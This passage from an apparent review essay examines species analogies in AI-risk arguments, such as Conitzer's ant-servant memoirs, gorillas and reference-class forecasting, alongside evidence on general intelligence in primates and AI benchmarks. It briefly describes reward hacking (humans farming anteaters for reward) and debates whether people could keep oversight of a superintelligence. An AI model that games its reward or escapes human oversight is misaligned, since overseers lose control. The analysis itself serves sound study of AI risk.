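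The most elaborate species comparison in this literature is in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Here the weaker species has the influence that gorillas lacked. Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow managed to align humans, so that humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He worries that a superintelligence would have options no human could have dreamed of, and that human concepts would be a poor guide to choosing among them. He does not ask whether it would obey or whether it should. He cannot illustrate his worry directly, because any option he could describe would be one a human had thought of, so he writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

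In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and spear anteaters. They are devoted to these tasks and never develop science. When a disease kills many of the ants, the humans don't know what to do and are not especially troubled. The ants get everything they knew how to ask for, but that did not include the medicine they needed.

The next humans have more freedom and are rewarded with deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and release them beside the colonies to spear them. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the system's designers did not intend. In the usual examples, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, the designers could have foreseen the problem. Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody can explain the farms to them afterwards.

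In three later memoirs, restrictions on what the humans do are meant to prevent such surprises, and in each a fungus destroys many colonies. In one, the humans may study whatever they like in their free time, but their work for the ants stays the same. They identify the fungus but keep building bridges. Conitzer suggests that this could result from training an AI on demonstrations of what to do. In another, the humans may only give information, as in proposals for AI that answers questions and never acts. They tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infection. In the third, the humans may act on what they have learned, but only in ways the ants could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug.

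The sixth memoir removes nearly all the restrictions. The ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, but the humans otherwise do as they see fit. They fill Mars and then other planets with laboratories for protecting the ants, who stay on Earth and do not know what a planet is. Some readers might accept this. Conitzer wonders whether the ants would have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly different hills, which the rule forbids.

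In the final memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has concluded, after some controversy, that certain ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that could understand the choice would no longer be much like ants. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants.

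Conitzer concedes that the comparison is "very much broken" in some respects. Ants could never bring any of this about. Humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. Human readers may also sympathise with the enslaved humans, who are supposed to stand in for machines, and the memoirs leave obvious questions unanswered, such as how these humans learned to write. He sets these problems aside because he is interested only in what success would look like, not in how to achieve it.

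Bartha's test shows why this is a good defence. The problem in the memoirs arises because the stronger party has options that the weaker party cannot conceive of, whichever party made the other, so the conceded differences are not critical. Dennett might be less convinced, because his rule of thumb is that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and spear-carrying servants of ants are far from reality. But the unreal part is the history, and Conitzer draws no conclusion from it.

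A difference in what the weaker party can learn could weaken Conitzer's argument. Ants cannot understand infection. If the ants were replaced with people from the fourteenth century, the memoir about giving information would turn out well, because someone could tell them to boil their water and kill the rats, and could eventually teach them why. Conitzer acknowledges that several of his stories rely on the ants being fundamentally incapable of understanding, and that if AI ends up only somewhat beyond us, people could still usefully weigh in on decisions after much effort and help. He doubts that AI will stop there, given how recently humans appeared. He also thinks quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp, since a century of work has produced little intuitive understanding of it. This example does not fully support his argument, because physicists who lack that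 intuition can still check the theory's predictions and build devices with it. Overseers might likewise judge a plan that they could not have invented.

### The smaller gap

If the memoirs are right, many alignment methods would work badly for a superintelligence, so Conitzer asks why so many talented researchers pursue them. He answers that many of these researchers have a smaller gap in mind, sometimes without noticing. They may picture AI that vastly outdoes people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but is worse in others. Such a system could release a lethal organism but be unable to keep itself running for a year afterwards. They may picture a shallow but very effective imitator of humans, or a system of modest ability that could build a much more powerful successor. Others may imagine a machine that is intellectually far superior to humans but has no access to what being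 human is like. Conitzer admits that his own analogy becomes strained in this last case.

He thinks the uneven kind of AI is more realistic than AI that is slightly better than people at everything, and that research on it is worthwhile whether or not true superintelligence ever arrives. His complaint is about clarity, since he thinks the methods researchers can test today are the least likely to carry over to AI that compares to us as we compare to ants.

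The same complaint applies to species comparisons in general. Someone who argues from ants that oversight is hopeless, and then applies this to a system that is brilliant at programming and mediocre at persuasion, has switched to a different capability gap partway through the argument. The ant story supports the claim that if the gap were as wide as the one between ants and humans, people would have no real oversight even of a perfectly loyal system, but it does not make such a gap any more likely. The claim is still useful because the gorilla story suggests that hostile or indifferent goals are the whole problem.

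### Vividness and probability

Unlike Conitzer, Carlsmith uses the second species argument only as a quick intuition pump. He has a reservation about the mood it creates, because it presents the new minds mainly as competitors. As a contrast to the bears, he describes a film about a diver who visits an octopus every day until the octopus rides on his hand. This example is as memorable as the gorilla but leaves a listener in quite a different mood. Carlsmith expects some AIs to be funny and gracious, at least when they need to be, and he wants people to prepare for curiosity and confusion as well as fear.

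The main objection to these stories is that a vivid story makes an outcome easy to imagine, and people may mistake that ease for likelihood. Someone who has just heard about gorillas may think humans will probably lose control, while someone who has heard about dogs may expect a comfortable future. Both already knew how people treat gorillas and dogs, and neither has learned anything about AI, so any new difference between their estimates comes from the choice of story.

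Defenders can reply that people also neglect dangers they find hard to picture, so a vivid story may correct a mistake. Harris and Russell both seem to have had this in mind when they appealed to their audiences' feelings. But a story can only correct an estimate if someone has other grounds, such as Carlsmith's six premises, for thinking the estimate too low.

Experiments on how people respond to messages about AI risk give the objection some support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes one in which every story about harm from AI increased readers' concern, but stories about identifiable victims increased it significantly more than statistical ones. Readers rated the stories with identifiable victims as more vivid, and the paper attributes the extra concern to this. However, being more concerned about a harm is not the same as thinking it more probable, and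 people may reasonably care more about a harm once they can picture it.

Other results suggest that frightening messages have limited effect. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom saw headlines portraying AI as a catastrophic risk. The headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This finding is about what moves people to act, and people might think extinction fairly likely but still respond more to a message about their children.

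None of these experiments used a species comparison. Researchers could easily run a direct test by telling one group about gorillas, another about dogs and a third about tapeworms, then asking everyone how likely humans are to lose control of superintelligent AI. Any consistent difference between the groups would show how much the choice of animal alone can change an estimate.

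## Species comparisons as a reference class

Someone who distrusts vivid stories can instead count how often a less intelligent party has kept control of a more intelligent one, and start their estimate for AI from that frequency. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, as saying that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. This claim depends on which past cases are counted.

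### The outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described the outside view in a 1993 paper on how managers take risks. Taking the outside view means setting aside the details of a case and forecasting from what happened in similar cases. Kahneman had learned its value in the 1970s, when he joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. The team's members guessed that they would finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they made that guess, one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled the similar teams he had known. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken between seven and ten years.

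The method worked because the expert remembered many teams and nobody doubted that his own team was the same kind. But most cases belong to several classes. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. As an Englishman he has at most a 10% chance of benefiting, but as a tuberculosis patient he has a 90% chance, and both figures are correct. This conflict is called the reference class problem. A doctor could look for records of Englishmen with tuberculosis in Madeira, but there might be only a handful, and adding more facts about Smith would shrink the class until he was its only member.

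Philosophers have often treated this as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including some that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He thinks the question of Smith's true chance of benefiting disappears once people accept that a probability is always relative to a description. On this view, Smith has one chance as an Englishman, another as a consumptive, and none apart from any description. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which of these numbers Smith should act on.

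The same problem arises for AI as for Smith. The chance of people losing control of AI might be high if it is classed as a cleverer species and low if it is classed as a technology. The two probabilities would not contradict each other, but a government deciding whether to permit superintelligence would still have to choose between them.

Many people who say they are taking the outside view aren't using a reference class. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists methods he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to expert surveys or markets, adjusting an estimate for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had earlier urged his colleagues to take the outside view far more often, guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.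 He thought the other methods were getting credit for the evidence forecasting researchers had gathered that reference classes help.

He recalls someone telling him that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better with many past takeoffs to consult. He recommends replacing the term "outside view" with "reference class" or "analogy". An analogy can rely on fewer cases and weaker similarities, so the gorilla comparison is an analogy until someone finds more cases.

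Some of his readers disagreed. One replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful word. Another still uses "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms. But even in this looser sense, an outside view requires a pattern, which takes more than one case.

### A sample of one

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds to an argument about superintelligence in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. The post's author finds the comparison compelling at first, but notices that it has "a sample size of 1" and looks for other animals of unequal intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with lions and leopards. They are presumably more intelligent than the cats, but they do not dominate those areas, and the cats kill them fairly often.

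The author considers three rules that would make the human case part of a pattern. Smarter animals might consistently face no threat from less smart ones, or might consistently wipe out the ones that threaten them, or the smartest animal in an area might control the whole ecosystem. The author, who claims no expertise, knows of no evidence for any of these. AI Impacts adds that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them in any sense. Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees and mice. In some pairs the smarter animal does dominate. Orcas, for example, kill great white sharks and can drive them away from a stretch of coast, though orcas are also much bigger.

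Humans dominate hundreds of species, including gorillas, tigers, rhinoceroses and wolves. A defender might count each of these as a separate case, but humans are the dominant party in every one, so we learn a lot about humans from them and little about what the next highly intelligent newcomer will do. Similarly, a doctor who gives a drug to one patient and measures her blood pressure 500 times learns very little about whether the drug works in other people.

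The dominated species also resemble one another. *Modeling the effects of climate risk on primates globally* (Teng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that closely related species often need similar habitats. If loggers clear a forest, they harm all the monkey species living there at once, so it would be odd to count ten such species as ten separate cases of human intelligence leading to dominance.

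### Laplace's rule

A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

He assumed that before anyone sees a case, every underlying rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A success is more probable if the rate is high, so after one success each rate counts in proportion to p. The chance of another success is then the average of p under this weighting, which is ∫p² dp divided by ∫p dp, both taken from 0 to 1. That is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. Here are three ways to apply the rule to species:

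| Class | Successes and cases | Estimate | Question the estimate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species with a large lead in intelligence over all others | 1 out of 1 | 0.67 | Will the next such species dominate the rest? |
| Species that humans have encountered and dominated | 500 out of 500 | 0.998 | Will humans dominate the next species they encounter? |
| Pairs of smarter and less smart species | 1 out of 20 | 0.09 | Does the smarter of two species dominate the other? |

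The estimates run from 9% to nearly 100%, and no fact about AI has changed between the rows. (The 500 and the 20 are round numbers for illustration.)

The 0.67 in the first row comes mostly from the starting assumption, because the rule gives 0.5 before there are any cases. Another common starting assumption, due to Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 0.75 for the same single success. With one case, the choice between two reasonable formulas changes the estimate by eight percentage points.

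The 0.998 in the second row is sound only if the cases are independent. Statisticians estimate that n equally correlated cases are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two. At r = 0.1, 500 species count as about ten independent cases, and Laplace's rule gives roughly 0.92. At r = 0.5 they count as two cases and the estimate is 0.75, and at r = 0.9 they count as 1.1 cases and it is 0.68. Nobody has measured r for dominance by humans, but it is presumably high because the dominant species is the same in every case. The row also has a selection problem, because someone who lists animals that humans dominate will leave out brown rats and mosquitoes, which people have long tried to get rid of.

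Critics of the gorilla argument can abuse the third row just as easily by adding pairs. The row combines humans and gorillas with nineteen pairs of other animals in which the smarter one does not dominate. With ninety-nine such pairs, the estimate would drop to 0.02, and pairing elephants with each of the well over 100,000 species of moth would bring it close to zero. Counting only living species also leaves out any that a smarter rival drove to extinction long ago, so the estimate may be biased in the critics' favour.

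### Which outcome to count

These estimates also depend on what counts as domination. It could mean extinction, decline, or a species' loss of control over its own future, and the share of animal species that humans have affected differs greatly among the three.

Extinction is the least common outcome. Teng and colleagues report that more than 500 species of land vertebrate have gone extinct, or are presumed to have, over the past 400 years. That is only 1 or 2 percent of the more than 35,000 known land vertebrate species.

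Decline is much more common. Re:wild's *The world’s 25 most endangered primates 2023–2025* reports that 466 of 721 listed primate species and subspecies (64%) are at risk of extinction. They include all the great apes other than humans. The rarest gorilla subspecies, the Cross River gorilla, has fewer than 250 mature individuals left. The main causes are the destruction of tropical forests, hunting, and diseases such as Ebola, so human decisions account for most but not all of the danger.

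According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), wild mammals make up 5% of total mammal weight, humans 36%, and livestock and pets 59%. The world's dogs together weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. Over the past 100,000 years, the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85%. These figures are uncertain because researchers had population estimates for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and modelled the rest, but the wild share would stay well below 10% under other assumptions.

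Loss of control is the most common outcome, at least for large land mammals, and it can happen without any decline. Cattle alone make up 38% of mammal weight, so a forecaster who counts only decline would record them as a great success, even though farmers control when cattle breed and die.

So the same human record can suggest a 1% or 2% chance of extinction, a 64% chance of serious danger, or near-certain loss of control, depending on which outcome is counted. AI Impacts includes extinction in its description of human dominance, but it says more precisely that human desires tend to prevail when humans and other animals want the same land. The dominance claim depends on this form of control, while an argument from animals to human extinction relies on a much rarer outcome. None of these outcomes measures oversight. Cattle are thriving and gorillas are endangered, but neither have any oversight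 of humans.

The count also depends on when it is made. A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman's point that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. A count made then would have included humans and chimpanzees among the pairs in which intelligence made no difference. Still, humans did great damage before they had cities or writing. Our World in Data estimates that there were probably fewer than 5 million people in the world when hunter-gatherers helped drive many of the largest mammals to extinction. Humans may therefore have dominated mammoths long before they had much power over chimpanzees.

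### Rival classes

AI systems are not animals, so a forecaster need not restrict the class to species. Hinton himself has offered an exception to the pattern he cites. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he wants developers to stop trying to dominate AI and to give it something like a mother's concern for her child. He later repeated the idea in Toronto, calling it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*.

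Billions of babies have done well under the care of someone far more capable, but this class has the same fault as the 500 dominated species, because one evolved instinct explains nearly all the cases. Natural selection favoured that instinct because children carry their mothers' genes, and nothing comparable links an AI to its users. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in October 2026 Hinton questioned whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could modify its own code. Mothers cannot rewrite their instincts, so the class contains no evidence on this point.

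Saying that babies control their mothers is also a stretch. A baby can get fed by crying, but it cannot judge its mother's plans or stop her from moving to another country. Children gain that kind of influence as they grow up and the capability gap closes. Hinton's reference class therefore gives some hope that a superintelligence would treat humans well, but not that humans could oversee it, since babies have about as little oversight of their mothers as gorillas have of humans.

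People who hire experts come closer to having oversight. Economists call the person hiring the "principal" and the person hired the "agent", and the agent often knows far more. Patients hire surgeons, and shareholders employ executives whose decisions they could not have made themselves. The economist Robin Hanson argued from this class in 2019 that economists' work on agency gives little reason to expect disaster merely because the agent is much smarter. The class contains many varied cases, and principals usually keep the power to dismiss the agent. But principals also have a lot of outside help. A patient can get a second opinion, courts punish fraud, and a surgeon who harms people may lose their licence. The gap in intelligence between principal and agent is also small compared with the one between humans and gorillas. The class may be a good guide to AI that is somewhat better than its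 overseers at a particular job, as long as courts and rival experts can still judge the work.

Another class consists of species that benefit each other, a relationship biologists call mutualism. It bears on a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. AI Impacts quotes him as writing that two species will have conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, which he hoped to avoid by merging people with machines. Many species that could harm each other do not fight until one is destroyed. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone. Humans could destroy honeybees but look after them because bees pollinate crops and make honey. In these examples, each side has something the other would find hard to replace. People would have to offer a superintelligence something similar, or they might be replaced,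 as horses were by tractors.

A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* thinks that AI safety researchers reason too much from chess and Go, where the smarter player wins. Those games supply thousands of fairly independent cases, which the animal comparisons lack. But chess is zero-sum, unlike most interactions in the world. The commenter's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. If one driver visibly commits to going straight, a rational opponent will swerve, and making that commitment takes no great intelligence. Nuclear deterrence works in a similar way. A less able party with a credible threat can therefore sometimes get its way, though a cleverer opponent might find a way to disarm the threat beforehand.

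Parasites, like babies, show that a less intelligent thing can control a more intelligent one. One group of fungi infects ants in tropical forests. An infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant, bites into a leaf or twig and dies there, in a good place for the fungus to release its spores. The fungus has no brain. It can steer the ant because natural selection has shaped it over a very long time to exploit that particular host, and the ant cannot work out what is happening. People would have far less time to find a way to control an AI like this, and the AI might notice.

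The largest rival class is technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate species. Suppose someone lists 1,000 real technologies and decides that people have kept control of every one. Laplace's rule then gives a 0.999 chance that they will keep control of the next. The same careless method gave a 0.998 chance of dominance when applied to the dominated species, so the two lists lead to opposite conclusions, each with near certainty.

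Past technologies also have a weakness as a reference class, because none of them has been more intelligent than its makers. Carlsmith explains why this might matter with the example of nuclear contamination. It is hard to clean up and contain, but it is not trying to spread, whereas an AI that sought power would work against the people who wanted to contain it. Even a flawless record with passive hazards would be weak evidence about that situation. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody has to build AI of that kind or give it that much power. This may be true, but it is a claim about how people will design and use AI, and a list of past technologies cannot establish it.

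### Only one general intelligence

Defenders of the species comparison have a good reply to the examples of leopards and moths. None of these animals has general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason about almost anything, so their encounters may show only that slightly greater intelligence does not outweigh claws or numbers. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that the other species all have so little intelligence that different traits decide what happens between them. Humans may have crossed a threshold, perhaps when they began to accumulate knowledge over generations, and their encounters with other species then had completely different outcomes. The post itself had already argued that there is a qualitative divide between humans and other animals, and that the side an animal is on matters more than its rank in intelligence.

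This reply removes the nineteen unfavourable pairs from the count, but it leaves only one case, as the commenter admits. Laplace's rule then gives 0.67, compared with 0.5 before any cases are counted. A single case can also support more than one lesson. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) likewise treats general intelligence as unique in the history of life, but stresses that humans seem to be the only species whose own way of surviving now threatens to end it. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the paper suggests, any species that develops general intelligence and technology will soon be able to destroy itself. One reader may conclude from the human case that general intelligence wins and another that it does not last, and there is no second case against which to test either conclusion.

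The reply is also no longer an outside-view argument. A forecaster needs a theory of why general intelligence matters to justify discarding the moths and keeping the gorillas, and the forecast then depends mostly on that theory. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, for example, participants soon stopped comparing animals and turned to sensible questions about mechanisms: whether AI could copy itself in minutes, whether expertise in every field at once would speed up discovery, and whether AI would understand its own workings better than people understand theirs.

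The threshold creates another difficulty, because humans are already above it. When humans met other species, only humans had general intelligence. If people build superintelligence, both parties will have it, and what happened to gorillas cannot show what would happen then. The nearest biological precedent may be the Neanderthals, whom Bostrom mentions alongside chimpanzees in his remark about the off switch. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe and Asia. But researchers still disagree about whether modern humans were smarter and how much competition contributed to the extinction. The two groups also interbred, and most people alive today have some Neanderthal ancestry.

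The post accepts that there may be a second divide, between people and future AI, but finds no reason to be 90% confident of it. Anyone that confident must be relying on an account of what AI will be able to do, because there is no clear case among species of one general intelligence far surpassing another.

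## Whether intelligence forms a single scale

Anyone who expects AI to surpass humans as humans surpassed gorillas is treating intelligence a bit like height, something every creature has some amount of. Yudkowsky used to draw this scale for lecture audiences, and his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, available on Read the Sequences, describes the drawing. In everyday life people deal only with other humans, so they imagine a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky's line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and continues far to the right. The drawing suggests that a small improvement could take an AI from dull to brilliant by human standards, with no reason for progress to stop there.

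Extending the species comparison from animals to machines relies on a single scale of intelligence. People observe that humans have power over gorillas, attribute this to a difference in intelligence, and say that AI will differ from humans in the same way. This argument requires "more intelligent than" to mean the same thing in both comparisons, for which a ranking of minds would be enough. Musk's suggestion that the gap between AI and humans might be larger than the one between humans and chimpanzees also requires the distances between minds to be comparable.

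Yudkowsky infers how far apart minds are in intelligence from their brain design. He writes that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so only minor "engine tweaks" separate them, whereas a chimpanzee is much further away. But chimpanzees also have all three parts, so this list can't show that they are far from humans. He could have cited brain size instead, since a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Even then, a small change in design might make a big difference in ability, so comparing designs doesn't establish how far apart the abilities are.

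Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right", which left Yudkowsky speechless. They may both have been correct, because it is unclear whether the line measures anatomy, in which Einstein was close to other people, or what he could do in physics, in which he was very far from them.

### Ranking the primates

People have long arranged living things on a ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, with humans at or near the top. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised comparative psychologists for still relying on it. As Dewey (2007) explains in a psychology textbook, cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from chimpanzees. Each species has been evolving separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect a smooth progression of abilities from rat to cat to monkey to human, in which a slightly smarter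 rat would think like a cat and a smart monkey like a dull human.

The psychologist Gary Greenberg replied that the idea of evolutionary improvement is still useful, and defended a modified ladder of increasingly complex levels. He may have conceded more than he needed to. Hodos and Campbell showed that living animals are not stages on the way to humans, but a ranking by ability doesn't require them to be, just as sports cars are faster than tractors without having developed from them. Whether animals can be ranked depends on whether the same species do better across different tests.

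Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, looked for this pattern in decades of published experiments on nonhuman primates. They found 30 usable procedures, of nine general kinds, covering 24 genera (groups of closely related species). In one kind, the animal had to work food off a bent wire. In another, it had to pull whichever of several crossing strings was tied to food. Other experiments tested whether an animal could remember where someone had hidden a reward, or adjust when the rewarded object changed. Deaner and colleagues combined experiments only if the procedures were nearly identical, left out infants, and ranked the genera on each procedure.

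They then fitted a model to the rankings:

Z_ij = θ_i + η_i,g(j) + ε_ij

Z_ij is how well genus i performs on procedure j. The first term, θ_i, is the genus's general ability, the second, η_i,g(j), is any special talent or weakness it has for that kind of problem, and ε_ij is random error. None of the special talents or weaknesses was statistically significant, though they would account for much of the difference in performance if primates had mostly specialised minds. General ability alone put two genera in the right order in 194 of 229 comparisons (85%), and adding the special talents and weaknesses did not change that number. The great apes did significantly better than every other group.

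This is good evidence for a rough ranking among primates, though 85% probably overstates it, because Deaner and colleagues tested the model on the same rankings they had used to fit it. Some results also depend on very few animals. One memory experiment included only one gorilla, one chimpanzee and one orangutan. Every test used vision, and none involved social problems. Deaner and colleagues point out that several separate abilities might have evolved together, which would look much like one general ability. They still reject the ladder of nature and call the idea of ranking species on one dimension of intelligence flawed.

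### General factors

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and statisticians summarise this with a single factor called *g*, which typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence for a similar factor in other animals. They use *g* for a factor that explains differences between members of one species, and *G* for one that explains differences between species.

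The best evidence for *g* comes from mice, where it usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation. Mice with a high *g* also did better on separate tests of reasoning, such as working out the meaning of a new item by elimination. Running speed, balance and fearfulness did not explain the result. As evidence for *G*, Burkart and colleagues cite an analysis of published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation and tended to be higher in species with larger brains.

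A factor that accounts for 40% sounds stronger than it is. Suppose there are k tests and the correlation between any two of them is r. The largest single factor then accounts for

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

of the variation. With five unrelated tests, r is 0 and the largest factor still accounts for 20%. To reach 40%, the correlation only has to be 0.25, which means that an animal's score on one test accounts for about 6% of the variation in its score on another. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that correlations this weak are common. In three earlier animal studies with 15 correlations each, 8, 6 and 12 of them were below 0.25. The general factor may be real in these animals, but someone who knew how well one of them did on a single test could predict little about the rest.

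*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that most birds tested so far show one factor, as mice and humans do, but that song sparrows showed two.

Even a strong *g* would not place different species on a single scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population, and does not measure how general any individual mind is. Suppose, for example, that some pocket calculators in a box have failing batteries. Those will do badly at addition, division and square roots alike, so a single factor will explain most of the differences between the calculators, even though none of them can do anything except arithmetic. Finding one factor in mice and another in humans gives each species its own scale, and the two scales may measure different things.

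Studies that test individuals from several species at once should help, but they have mostly failed to find a general factor. *A Modular Mind?* used data on individual animals from seven primate species. According to Burkart and colleagues, it covered 99 animals and 17 tasks and found neither *g* nor *G*. They suspect that individual scores were too noisy and the species too similar. A sample that runs from lemurs to great apes will produce a larger factor than one made up of close relatives, so the size of the factor depends partly on which animals researchers test.

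### Apes and children

The most relevant comparison for the gorilla argument is between humans and other apes on the same tests. Burkart and colleagues describe a study in which Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze and learning a solution by watching.

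The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. The children did better than both ape species on the social tasks. If the species differed only in their position on a single scale, the children's lead should have appeared in both kinds of task. The children were two years old, however, and the humans who decide what happens to gorillas are adults, who would do much better on the physical tasks as well. But adults have spent years learning from other people, so their lead in physical reasoning may have grown partly out of the social skills that the children already had.

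Researchers disagree about whether these tasks reveal a general factor, or *g*. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed data from 15 of the tasks, they found two groups of related abilities in chimpanzees and three in children, but no *g* in either. Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees, found a *g* and estimated its heritability at 53%. Burkart and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistical method, including whether researchers sort the tasks into categories before analysing the results.

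Chimpanzees have also appeared to beat humans at a memory task. *A Circuit Model for Working Memory* describes the experiment by Inoue and Matsuzawa, in which a touchscreen briefly showed the numerals 1 to 9 and then covered them with white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A trained chimpanzee did this better than the humans. Critics of the single scale like this result because it seems to put a chimpanzee ahead of people on a basic part of intelligence.

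The result has not held up well as a difference between species. The chimpanzee, Ayumu, had practised a great deal and the humans had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave people practice on the task, and their accuracy came to match Ayumu's. Cook and Wilson (2010) found much the same. Low scores on this kind of task also do not always show poor memory. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), chimpanzees did worse as the number of numerals increased even when the numerals stayed visible, so part of their difficulty was in putting numbers like 12, 13 and 16 in order. Bats are a better example of animals that outdo people, because they are far better at interpreting sonar and practice is unlikely to change that.

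### AI benchmarks

Models can take hundreds of the same tests, so a common factor should be easier to study in AI than in apes. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced an index that gives each model one capability score based on many benchmarks. It uses an equation of roughly this form:

expected score = σ(a_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. In practice, a single value of C_m predicts a lot about a model's scores on different benchmarks, which it could not do if models had completely different strengths. The earlier *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark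 scores between language models, about twice the usual figure for *g* in humans.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) also reports variation that a single number doesn't capture. After general capability, the next most important pattern was that some models were relatively good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples, hence the title.

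The 80% may not show that intelligence is one thing, because companies train language models in similar ways on similar text, and newer, larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Someone who tested children aged four to fourteen would likewise find that scores in spelling, long jump and geography were correlated, because all three improve with age. To find out whether these abilities share a deeper cause, the tester would have to compare children of the same age, and researchers would similarly need to compare models of about the same size and date.

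A capability score also compares AI systems with one another, not with people. *General intelligence disentangled* explains that scores from this family of statistical models are relative to the population used to estimate them, so they can't properly be compared with another population's scores, even if both populations took the same tests. Epoch AI's index may therefore be a good guide to which of two language models is more capable, but it does not place either model past Einstein on Yudkowsky's line.

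Models that score well overall can still differ greatly in particular respects. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found large differences in how often leading models guessed when they did not know a fact. Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is surely a cognitive ability, and it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust an answer. A defender of the single scale could say that guessing is a habit developers can train in or out and has little to do with intelligence, but that is only partly true.

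In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect this unevenness to last. They call AI "strange", in contrast to "familiar" human intelligence, because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. A normally reliable image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways no human can see. Some critics conclude that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to human optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't fall for them. They think an odd failure and a high IQ test score are both weak evidence about a system's general intelligence.

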